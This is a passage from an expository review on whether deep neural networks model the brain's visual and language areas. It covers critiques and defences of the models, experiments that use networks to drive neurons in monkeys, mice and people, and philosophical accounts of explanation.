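The journal published the article with more than two dozen commentaries. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) object that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without offering better ones. They argue that a scientific understanding of vision requires image-computable models, which take any image as input, and a shared way of comparing them. They think building a separate model for each phenomenon would fragment the field. They also describe plans to add more comparisons with people to Brain-Score.

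Image-computable models are useful because they take pixels as input, so the same model can be tested in any experiment that uses images, and its failures can be found. If a model of crowding instead takes a list of lines and squares, nobody can test whether it also recognises a dog, or whether it is compatible with a separate model of colour.

Bowers's group replied that they had never proposed abandoning deep networks, and that a model can explain something important without recognising photographs. Their example was a 1992 network by John Hummel and Irving Biederman. It recognises only simple line drawings, but it accounts for people's sensitivity to an object's parts and the relations between them, because it represents objects in those terms. The group said they support shared tests and were building MindSet, a set of controlled experiments for networks that take images as input.

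The two sides therefore disagree less about shared tests than about whether a model must accept photographs as input. A public benchmark can include controlled experiments, provided it reports the effect of each manipulation. Demanding a better alternative is a weak defence of current networks, because the best available model can still be wrong about how people recognise objects.

Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish two uses of networks that people in this dispute often confuse. A statistical tool helps scientists do something else, such as track an animal's movements in video, and need not resemble a brain. A model expresses a theory of what is being studied, so its mistakes count against that theory. Wichmann and Geirhos consider networks excellent tools and promising models, but in 2023 they judged that networks were not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects at a glance.

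They also warn that one network's failure doesn't show that every network would fail. A network trained only on photographs may fail on line figures because it has never seen any. People manage without special training, so the failure is still evidence against that network as a model of an adult, but it is weaker evidence against the architecture.

### Training networks to be more like people

If training causes some of the differences, better training should reduce them. In 2025 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used data from the same experiment as Avitan and Golan, in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. The data included millions of choices but only a few thousand pictures, too few to retrain a large network without making it worse at other things. The team therefore kept a large network fixed and trained a small addition to it to reproduce the choices. They used the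 combined network to generate millions of human-like choices about ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks on those.

The retrained networks agreed better with new human judgements, on both fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog, and broad ones, such as between animals and vehicles. They also tended to be less certain where people took longer to decide, and they generalised better to unfamiliar images. The agreement is weak evidence that the networks work as people do, because they were trained on judgements of the same kind. The other two results are better evidence. However, judgements of similarity depend on what people know about objects as well as on how they see them.

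Other groups have changed the images used to train networks, or trained them on brain recordings. In 2025 Zejin Lu and colleagues reported imitating the development of a child's eyesight by starting with blurred images that had little contrast or colour and gradually making them clearer. Their networks relied on shape more than any others reported until then, and resisted distortions and adversarial changes better. Joel Dapello and colleagues had earlier adjusted networks to match recordings from IT in six macaques. Networks that matched IT more closely made more human-like errors and resisted adversarial changes better, but these benefits didn't extend to kinds of object missing from the recordings.

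None of these methods has removed all the differences. Bowers cites a 2026 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in which models that combine vision and language failed most of the MindSet experiments. In 2024 Netta Ollikka and colleagues found that people recognised objects in odd poses better than every model tested except Google's Gemini. When people saw the images only briefly, their accuracy fell to the level of the standard vision networks. This suggests that people need extra time to process such images, perhaps through loops in cortex. But even after brief viewing, people and those networks made different mistakes, so the extra processing can't be the only difference between them.

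## Can a network tell us how to change cortical activity?

A network that makes different mistakes from people may still predict cortical activity well enough to help researchers change it. They can use the network to find an image or sentence that should make chosen neurons unusually active or quiet, then show it to an animal or a person.

Using a network to find an image that strongly activates a neuron is a harder test of the network than predicting responses to more photographs. Suppose a neuron responds to faces, but the network's prediction for that neuron depends on hair. Most photographs contain both or neither, so the prediction will usually be right for new photographs too. But if you search for the image with the highest predicted response, you may get hair without a face, and the neuron will barely respond. Such searches tend to find a network's errors, which is why a similar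 search produces adversarial images.

### Searching for the right stimulus

The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* calls the procedure a closed-loop experiment. It has four steps:

1. Show many stimuli and record how the neurons respond.
2. Fit a network to predict those responses.
3. Search for a new stimulus with a very high or very low predicted response.
4. Show the new stimulus and measure what the neurons do.

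For images, the search often starts from random pixels and repeatedly applies

x ← x + η ∂r̂/∂x

Here x stands for the pixels, r̂ for the predicted response and η for a small step size. The computer uses backpropagation, but it changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. To activate one neuron without its neighbours, researchers also penalise images that are predicted to activate the neighbours. Some searches use an image generator to keep the results looking natural, and *NEvo* (2026) extends the approach to video.

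Without the fourth step, the experiment tests only the model. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) described in words what individual neurons in monkey V1 and V4 seem to respond to, then generated images from those descriptions. It tested the images on simulated neurons, so the real neurons might respond differently.

Experimenters can also make a neuron fire strongly without any model of cortex. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a program showed monkeys a batch of images for a tenth of a second each, then used a neuron's firing rates to design the next batch. A strong response is therefore evidence for a network only if the network predicted it in advance.

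### Driving chosen neurons in monkeys and mice

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design images that would change activity in area V4 of three macaques. The network had been trained to name the objects in more than a million photographs, and they linked its units to between 5 and 40 recorded neurons at a time. The synthetic images didn't resemble any object. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the neurons were on average about 40% more active for these images than for natural ones.

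The team then tried to activate one neuron while keeping the others quiet. For most of the neurons tested, the target's activity rose with little increase in the others. Kar and DiCarlo acknowledge that this control was incomplete, although the synthetic images worked much better than the best natural ones. They also report that control was better where the network had predicted responses to natural images more accurately, which suggests that ordinary prediction scores have some practical value.

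A good score on natural images doesn't guarantee a good score on synthetic ones. MIT News reports that the model was nearly 90% accurate for natural images and about 54% accurate for synthetic ones. An image can still drive a neuron strongly if the error in the prediction isn't too large.

In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) re-examined the V4 recordings with 38 networks. Using weighted sums of ResNet-50's units fitted to natural images, they predicted responses to other natural images well, with correlations above 0.6, at 85% of recording sites. For synthetic images, only 38% of sites reached that level, and 40% had correlations below 0.4. Weighted sums fitted to synthetic images failed almost completely on natural ones. The network's units could therefore describe the neurons' responses to either kind of image, but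 weighted sums fitted to one kind generalized poorly to the other.

Better object recognition may not solve this problem. Ren and Bashivan found that a network's accuracy on unusual pictures of objects didn't indicate how well it predicted V4 responses to synthetic images. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes often predicted these responses better, though the most resistant networks weren't necessarily the best.

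Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, ran the loop in mouse V1. On the first day they showed five mice 5,100 natural images each and recorded from more than 2,000 neurons per mouse. Overnight they trained a small convolutional network on the recordings, with eye position, pupil size and running speed as extra inputs. They then chose 150 neurons per mouse and searched for the image that should excite each one most. Over the following days they showed these images to the same neurons, along with several alternatives matched for brightness and contrast:

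| Alternative to the network's image | Neurons that preferred the network's image | Clear preference for the network's image | Clear preference for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a simpler, mostly linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best small patch of stripes | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best patch from 5,000 new natural images | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The whole natural image that contained that patch | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

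The network's images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, rather than the simple bars or stripes expected from textbook accounts of V1, which go back to Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats. The experiment therefore revealed something about mouse V1 that experiments with standard stimuli had missed. But the team had chosen neurons that responded reliably and that their models predicted reasonably well, so the results may overstate how well the network models V1 as a whole.

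A network can also predict which changes to an image won't affect a neuron's response. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers generated several different images that should all excite the same V1 neuron. For comparison, they made random changes to the neuron's best image, keeping the results closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the generated images were. These altered versions produced only 55% as much activity, so the network had evidently captured something more specific than overall similarity to the best image.

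### Changing activity in people

Researchers have used similar methods with functional MRI. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, a program generated 100 images from each of 1,000 categories, picked the categories closest to a desired pattern of brain activity, and refined images from those. Functional MRI measures the combined activity of many neurons, so this control is much coarser than in the animal experiments.

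*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to the language areas of the left hemisphere. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner. The team fitted a weighted sum of units from one layer of the language model GPT2-XL to the average response to each sentence. On sentences left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.38, with a noise ceiling of 0.56.

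They then used the model to rank about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts and picked the 250 with the highest predicted responses ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). In three new people, the drive sentences produced a response 86% larger than ordinary sentences did, and the suppress sentences produced one 98% smaller. In four more people, who read the sentences in blocks of one type, the differences were in the same direction but smaller, at 13% and 57%.

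The suppress sentences included "We were sitting on the couch", and the drive sentences included "Turin loves me not, nor will". Tuckute and colleagues found that responses depended heavily on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. A much simpler model based on those two properties might have picked many of the same sentences. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT2-XL contains the relevant information than that it processes sentences the way language areas do.

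The predictions for individual sentences were also only modestly accurate. The correlation between predicted and actual responses in the new people was 0.43 across all 1,500 sentences, but the extreme sentences helped to raise it, and it was 0.30 for the 1,000 ordinary ones. In a further test on two people, the team altered random sentences instead of searching for existing ones. This raised activity by 57%, but attempts to lower activity failed, probably because the altered sentences often read like lists of words, which the model had not been fitted to.

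### Networks trained on recordings

Bashivan's and Tuckute's teams took task-trained networks and used recordings only to fit the mapping from the network to the brain. Walker and colleagues trained the whole network on recordings. Both approaches can control cortical activity, but success with each supports a different conclusion.

If a network learns to name objects without any brain data, and its features also predict and control activity in V4, this suggests that V4 has those features because they are useful for recognising objects. A network trained on recordings gets its features from the neurons themselves, so even if it works just as well, we learn much less about why the neurons respond as they do.

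*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a network that models mouse visual cortex. The team trained the network's core, which is shared across mice, on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos. The recordings covered about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. The team then froze the core and fitted only the rest of the network to new mice, including the parts that adjust for eye position and behaviour and those that link the core to each neuron.

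The shared core greatly reduced the data needed to model a new mouse. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse, the typical neuron's predicted and actual responses to new natural videos had a correlation of 0.65, after correction for noise. Networks trained on one mouse alone needed more than 60 minutes.

Wang and colleagues also tested the network on moving stripes, flashing dots, noise patterns, moving dots and still photographs, none of which were in its training data. For moving stripes, 16 minutes of the new mouse's responses to natural video were enough for a correlation above 0.55, or about 30% of the explainable variance. Networks trained on a single mouse again needed more than an hour. Among the 43% of neurons with the clearest preference for one orientation, the network's estimate was typically within 7 degrees of the measured preference. This is good evidence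 that the network learned more than the regularities of natural videos, although much of the variation remained unexplained.

The weights linking the core to each neuron also carried some information about anatomy. A simple classifier used them to sort neurons into 11 types of excitatory cell and was right 32% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. Cell types lie at different depths, but the weights still helped when the classifier already had each neuron's depth. This shows that different cell types respond somewhat differently, but it doesn't mean that the network contains counterparts of those types.

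Wang and colleagues report that networks trained on recordings are overtaking networks trained on tasks at predicting cortical activity. In people, there is often too little data for this approach. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) calls it infeasible to train a deep network from scratch on functional MRI, because the network has far too many weights for the available recordings, so it starts from a network trained on ImageNet. However, *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* shows that training on functional MRI alone can work, at least for some visual areas.

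### From changing the image to stimulating the brain

A network that can predict a neuron's responses to new images describes well how the neuron's output depends on what the animal sees, but the network's intermediate steps may still be wrong. A network with loops and its unrolled version give the same outputs for every image, so no image could show which is closer to cortex. The number of steps is also uncertain. Walker and colleagues used three shared convolutional layers to model mouse V1, whereas *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes two-layer models of V1 in mice and monkeys.

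The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi can't settle whether we can use a network to work out how to change cortical activity, because they require a close match across whole layers, and control experiments usually test a few chosen neurons.

Direct stimulation of cortex is a more demanding test because it changes activity partway along the pathway, and the result depends on how later stages process that activity. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used a network to predict how small electric currents in IT would change two monkeys' choices. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues had earlier compared similar simulations with completed experiments.

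An electrode affects all the neurons around it, so the network's units need positions. Mehrer and colleagues therefore trained networks with Margalit and colleagues' spatial loss, which arranges units on a simulated sheet of cortex. They showed the monkeys 4,000 images and moved a simulated grid of 64 electrodes over the sheet until its responses best matched those of the real grid. They modelled the effect of a current on a unit at distance d from the electrode as

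Δr = min(r₀ + γf, r_max) × e^(−d/λ)

Here r₀ is the baseline firing rate, f is the number of pulses per second and γ is the strength of their effect. The first part sets the effect at the electrode, which can't exceed r_max, 200 spikes per second. The second part makes the effect fade with distance over a length λ, which grows with the current. If λ is half a millimetre, for example, the effect falls to 37% at half a millimetre and 14% at one millimetre.

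For each candidate site, the team generated series of seven images, with gradual changes that should raise the site's activity. In the task, a monkey saw one image from a series and had to match it to the first or last image. The team simulated this task with and without stimulation, then tested the most promising combinations of site and images in the monkeys.

In the first experiment, combinations with larger predicted effects tended to have larger actual effects, with correlations of 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other. But stimulation didn't reliably shift the monkeys' choices in the intended direction. The second experiment used more candidate sites but only one monkey, because the signal from the other's implant had deteriorated. The monkey's choices shifted in the intended direction, but the correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.09.

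Each experiment therefore supports only part of the claim that the network can guide stimulation. The team also had no time to test randomly chosen sites and images, so it isn't clear that the network's choices were better than chance. Even a clear success would mainly have tested the step from IT activity to the monkey's choice and left the steps between the eye and IT uncertain.

### Visual prostheses

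The most likely medical use is in visual prostheses, which stimulate the brain directly to replace lost sight. Existing prototypes target early visual cortex, which contains a map of the visual field, so a current at one electrode makes a person see a spot of light in a predictable place. Researchers have enabled people to see letters and simple shapes by stimulating through several electrodes. The number of electrodes limits the detail, and these early areas represent only simple features.

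Stimulating higher areas might make people see whole objects. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and colleagues described a man with epilepsy who, when they stimulated a face-selective area, saw illusory faces on whatever he was looking at. When they stimulated colour-selective sites, he saw rainbows. But higher areas have no simple map of the visual field to show which electrodes to use, and Mehrer and colleagues hope that networks can help choose them.

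They simulated the effect by stimulating face-selective units in their network and turning the resulting activity back into pictures. In one picture a cat's tail became a second face, and in another a bear's face grew larger. The resemblance to the man's report is encouraging, but an image generator produced these pictures from simulated activity, so they don't show what a person would see.

Bashivan has also suggested that images designed with a network might one day help treat mood disorders, by changing activity in areas that process emotion. That would first require a good model of the neurons involved.

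Mehrer and colleagues matched their network to each monkey's cortex by showing the monkey thousands of pictures. To build a prosthesis for a blind person, researchers would also need a different way to match the network, such as stimulating one electrode at a time and asking the person to describe what appears.

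## When does a network explain cortex as well as predict it?

Researchers can use a network to choose images or stimulation sites without knowing how cortex works. Höfling and colleagues therefore suggest that accurate prediction may be enough for a network used as a tool, but that a claim about how cortex computes needs stronger evidence.

Prediction and explanation are easy to confuse because "explain" has a statistical meaning as well as an ordinary one. Saying that a network "explains" half the variance in a neuron's responses means only that its predictions account for half of the variation. *On using deep neural networks as models of sensory systems* points out that scientific writing sometimes mixes the two meanings.

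Philosophers disagree about what an explanation needs beyond prediction. Their accounts are easiest to compare on a single case, a convolutional network that is trained to name objects in photographs and whose late layers predict about half of the explainable variance in IT.

### Matching parts to parts

A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system, how they are organised, and how their activity produces the phenomenon being explained. It should also let you predict what would happen if you changed one of the parts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives examples of such interventions from biology, including drugs that act on one kind of receptor and light that controls chosen neurons.

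In 2011 David Kaplan and Carl Craver turned this idea into a test for models in neuroscience. A model's variables must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. The object-recognition network seems to fail immediately, because its units don't spike, a single unit can both excite and inhibit others, and the network was trained by backpropagation.

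Cao and Yamins (2021), in the first part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that such a network can pass. Every description of a mechanism leaves something out, and physiologists who study IT usually record firing rates and ignore most of the cell's chemistry. A model of firing rates is equally detailed. Similarly, engineers describe a computer chip as a set of logic gates even though its voltages vary continuously, and the description is accurate as long as the chip doesn't run too fast.

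Cao and Yamins add two requirements to stop abstraction from going too far. First, the model must run, meaning it produces the right behaviour on new input of the kind the animal gets. A diagram with one box for each visual area is too coarse, because it can't recognise a dog in a photograph. Second, the model must map to a brain in the same way that one brain maps to another. Neurons in one monkey's IT have no exact counterparts in another's, but weighted sums of one monkey's neural responses seem to predict the other's fairly well. Cao and Yamins therefore allow nothing more flexible than weighted sums of network units.

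These requirements exclude some accurate models. Cybenko's proof implies that a network with one enormous hidden layer could imitate what the ventral stream does, but it would have no separate counterparts for V4 and IT. The requirements also exclude the deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a pyramidal cell, because its seven layers don't correspond to seven parts of the cell.

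The object-recognition network does better as an explanation. It can be run, weighted sums of its units' activity link it to the brain, and its early, middle and late layers tend to match V1, V4 and IT in that order. Cao and Yamins accept that the match is imperfect and that a complete model will probably need feedback.

### Can abstraction excuse any mismatch?

A critic could object that it is too easy to claim a network explains cortex if we can dismiss any difference between them as irrelevant detail. If we dismiss enough differences, the claim is no longer interesting. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, consider the claim that the brain, like a deep network, transforms its input nonlinearly. This must be true, but it applies to everything the brain does, so it doesn't explain how the brain does any particular thing.

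Cao and Yamins's requirements rule out that extreme but not milder cases. Any network that recognises objects meets the requirement that a model can run, and Cao and Yamins acknowledge that weighted sums may be too permissive. A weighted sum can give a rare kind of unit a large weight, so a network could pass with far fewer face-selective units than IT has face-selective neurons.

A better safeguard is for researchers to state in advance which features of the network they claim exist in cortex. If the claim covers only firing rates shortly after a photograph appears, a failure to predict those rates counts against it, but the network's lack of spikes does not.

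Kaplan and Craver's condition about causal relations is harder to meet, because most studies only compare activity. Activity in two layers could resemble activity in V4 and IT even if the step between the layers were nothing like the one between the areas. Direct evidence about such steps isn't always available. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) notes that many mechanistic models represent processes too abstract to measure alongside the phenomenon.

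In 2022 Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love tested the order of the layers more directly by translating recorded brain activity into activity in a network's layers and checking whether the network could still categorise the images. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, reports that even activity from earlier visual areas worked only when it entered the network at a late layer. This is evidence against matching successive layers to successive areas, but not against a resemblance between late layers and IT.

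### Explaining cortex by its task

Biologists also explain why organisms have the traits they do. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because fast swimming requires a streamlined body, and this explanation is informative even if you don't know how either body grows. In 2023 Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs argued that researchers can use networks to answer similar questions about the brain. If a network trained only on a task develops a property that the brain also has, the brain may have it because the task requires it.

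People find upside-down faces especially hard to recognise. Dobs and colleagues found the same difficulty in networks trained to tell faces apart, but not in networks trained to recognise objects, even when their training included as many faces. A network trained to tell cars apart had trouble with upside-down cars. The difficulty can therefore develop without special machinery for faces, in a system that learns to make fine distinctions between things it is always shown the same way up.

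The same reasoning applies to IT. If a network that learned only to name objects has features that predict responses in IT, perhaps IT has such features because they are useful for recognising objects. This explanation could be right even if cortex doesn't learn by backpropagation, because it is about what learning or evolution produced, not how they produced it.

Cao and Yamins, in the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), describe when such explanations fail. If a task has many very different solutions, the brain's solution may be largely an accident of history. They think object recognition has few solutions, an idea that Yamins and Nayebi's theorems later made precise. The explanation also fails if the property results from chance, from how brains develop or from the need to save energy, rather than from selection for the task.

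It is also unclear which task matters for IT. Networks trained without labels predict visual cortex about as well as networks trained with them, so IT's features may not exist specifically for naming objects and might be useful for almost anything an animal does with its eyes. Dobs and colleagues had stronger evidence because they compared networks trained on different tasks, and only some of those networks developed the property.

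### The same problem or the same method?

In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Marr used the cash register as an example. Two registers can give the same total for every purchase even if one adds in decimal with gears and the other in binary with transistors.

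The object-recognition network and a monkey differ in implementation, and they solve only roughly the same problem, since sorting photographs into a thousand categories is a small part of what a monkey's visual system does. The main dispute is about the algorithmic level. A match with IT is more informative about this level than accuracy on ImageNet, because it compares representations inside the two systems. But different steps can produce the same representation, just as a cash register can add in binary and display the total in decimal. A feedforward network might therefore develop features like those in IT even if cortex needs recurrent connections to compute them.

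Cao and Yamins doubt that Marr's algorithmic level exists in the form he expected, a short series of intuitive steps. Evolution and training may produce systems that nobody can summarise this way. If so, there may be no simple algorithm for IT and the network to share, and researchers will have to compare their activity and causal structure instead.

### Where the two sides talk past each other

Colaço and colleagues, neuroscientists and philosophers including Craver, think asking only whether deep networks explain the visual system hides several separate disagreements. They propose five guidelines, which the table applies to the object-recognition network.

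| Guideline | What people should specify |
|---|---|
| Define "explanation" | Whether it requires an accurate causal description or only insight into general principles |
| Say what about the brain needs explaining | For example, how IT neurons respond to photographs, or how people perceive shape |
| Say what about the model does the explaining | For example, its late features or its order of layers, but perhaps not its learning rule |
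| Say how much the model explains | Which parts of the answer it provides and which must come from other models |
| Say what must be intelligible, and to whom | The network itself, or the link between its units and neurons |

Some critics and defenders are answering different questions. Much of the evidence Bowers and colleagues collected is about how people perceive shapes and the relations between parts, while Cao and Yamins's argument is mainly about how neurons respond to briefly shown photographs. A network could explain some of those neural responses and still fail as a model of shape perception. Similarly, someone who objects that cortex doesn't use backpropagation may be disputing a claim the modeller never made.

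Researchers also disagree about which requirements a model should meet first. One may insist on realistic neurons and another on the ability to recognise objects. Each requirement rules out some wrong models, but *On using deep neural networks as models of sensory systems* argues that nobody knows in advance which requirement will lead to the right model sooner.

The guidelines can't settle every dispute. Both sides may want a mechanistic explanation of IT's responses to photographs, and agree that the network's late features are supposed to provide it, but still disagree about whether IT uses those features or others that usually accompany them. They would need experiments to find out.

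### From prediction to likeness

Guest and Martin examined the argument that a network works as the brain does because it predicts brain data. A network that works as the brain does should predict brain data, but a network that works differently could predict the data too. The argument's mistake is called affirming the consequent. Someone makes the same mistake by concluding from a wet street that it has rained, since the street may have been washed.

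The argument would be valid if every network that predicted brain data worked as the brain does. Guest and Martin point out that researchers don't act as if they believe this. If they did, then whenever an adversarial image showed that a network doesn't work as people do, they would have to conclude that it doesn't predict brain data either. Instead, they usually conclude that the network needs changing.

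A natural reply is that scientific evidence rarely proves a claim and only has to make it more probable. Bayes's rule shows by how much:

odds after = odds before × P(score | alike) / P(score | unlike)

The first probability is the chance that the network would score this high if it represents objects as IT does, and the second is the chance that it would if it doesn't. Suppose you start with a 20% chance that it does, or odds of 1 to 4. If 90% of networks that are like IT would score this well and only 10% of the others would, the odds rise to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. But if 80% of the others would also score this well, the probability rises only to 22%.

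The reply therefore needs evidence that models unlike the cortex would have predicted its activity less well. Cao and Yamins have some evidence of this, since untrained networks, shallower networks, the wrong layers of a trained network and neurons from other brain areas all predicted the recordings less well. They also borrow an example from the philosopher Ronald Giere. Watson and Crick's model of DNA fitted the pattern of spots in X-ray photographs, and scientists already knew enough about the patterns other molecules produce to judge that a very different structure would probably not have produced it.

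Neuroscientists know little about what wrong models of inferior temporal cortex (IT) would predict. When Han and colleagues used known networks in place of a brain, a model with a different design from the known network sometimes scored best. Cao and Yamins's comparisons are good evidence that training and depth matter, but they don't show that any one design is best, since trained networks with very different designs often get similar scores.

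Guest and Martin add that probabilistic arguments also depend on true premises. Choosing the best available explanation doesn't help much if none of the candidates is good.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the experiment had almost no chance of exposing the claim's flaws. Her *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses a paper in which Bowers and colleagues argue that many comparisons between networks and people fail even this minimal standard.

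Predicting responses to new photographs is a somewhat severe test, because a network that had only memorised the old ones would fail. But a network that relies on backgrounds could pass if the new photographs have the same kinds of background. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) mentions a more demanding method, which uses "controversial stimuli". Researchers look for images for which two models make different predictions, so that at least one model must be wrong.

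A model of human behaviour can do well on an ordinary prediction test and still behave very differently from people. One example is Centaur, a language model trained on people's responses in psychology experiments, which predicted new responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. In a comment on Mayo's article, Bowers describes giving Centaur a memory test in which it could often repeat 256 digits, while people can repeat about seven.

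According to Bowers, *Nature*, which had published Centaur, declined to publish this criticism, partly because Centaur's creators had acknowledged that the model was not a theory. Acknowledging this is a reasonable way to defend Centaur as a tool, but it means giving up the claim that Centaur explains how people think. Bowers also reports that reviewers often reject studies in which networks fail a test unless the researchers can offer a network that passes.

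### Judging a research programme

When a network fails a severe test, it may not be obvious which assumption was wrong. A prediction about IT depends on the network's architecture, training images and objective, and on the method that links its units to neurons. Doerig and colleagues approach this problem using the ideas of Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science. Lakatos described a research programme as a core of assumptions that researchers don't test directly, surrounded by a "belt" of more specific hypotheses that they do test.

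Astronomy provides an example. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain why Mercury strayed from its path, but nobody found one. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit and replaced Newton's.

For Doerig and colleagues, the core of the research programme is the idea that networks are the best way to understand how the brain computes, represents and learns. The belt around it consists of more specific, revisable claims, such as that a particular network represents objects in the same way as inferior temporal cortex (IT). An adversarial image can refute that claim without refuting the core, and it shows researchers what to improve. A programme is progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions and some of them turn out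 to be right. It is degenerating if researchers stop producing new ideas and keep confirming much the same ones.

Doerig and colleagues consider the network programme highly progressive. Researchers responded to objections about feedback by adding loops, and to objections about labels by training networks without them. Networks have also led to discoveries about IT. In 2020 Pinglei Bao and colleagues used AlexNet's features to arrange objects in a space with a few dimensions. Neurons across macaque IT responded along axes of this space, including neurons in regions that had no known preference.

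That map may not apply to people. In 2023 Elahe Yargholi and Hans Op de Beeck varied the shape and category of objects independently and found that category mattered much more than shape in organising the areas of the human brain that respond to objects.

A progressive record is a good reason to keep working with networks, but it is weaker evidence that any one of them explains IT, because a field can learn a lot from models that are wrong in important ways. The programme's core would also be hard to refute, because researchers could respond to almost any failure by trying another kind of network. Doerig and colleagues include networks with spikes, networks with dendrites, transformers and networks trained directly on recordings. The programme is more likely to lose support to an approach that makes more discoveries than to be refuted.

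### Replacing one mystery with another

Some critics worry that a network with millions of weights can't explain anything because it is too hard to understand. As Colaço and colleagues describe the complaint, we would be using one thing we don't understand to explain another.

Many neurons in V1 approximately follow a short formula called a Gabor filter, which describes a striped patch that fades towards its edges. You can tell from the formula how adding filters for another orientation would change which edges a model built from these filters detects, without running the model. Deep networks predict V1 responses better, as Cao and Yamins point out, but nobody has a comparable formula for them.

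Doerig and colleagues reply that networks are "transparent boxes". Researchers can read the activity of every unit, remove any connection, and train the network again on different images, which they can't do with a brain. They also don't need to understand every weight, because they choose the architecture, training data, objective and learning rule, and can change one at a time to see what difference it makes. For example, Dobs and colleagues' explanation of why upside-down faces are hard to recognise doesn't mention individual weights.

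But being able to inspect and alter every part of a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated computer chip running three video games. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. Those transistors carried out basic operations that the other games didn't need, so it would be wrong to conclude that they were specialised for that game. Jonas and Kording could recognise the mistake because engineers already knew how the chip worked.

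Experiments on a network also need matching experiments on the brain before they can show how cortex works. Removing face-selective units from Dobs and colleagues' network made it much worse at recognising faces. In 2015 Arash Afraz and colleagues used light to silence small groups of face-selective neurons in monkey IT, and the monkeys became slightly worse at telling male faces from female ones. These results are consistent, but the tasks and the amount of damage differed. A stronger test would use the network to predict which images a monkey will find harder when researchers silence a particular group of neurons.
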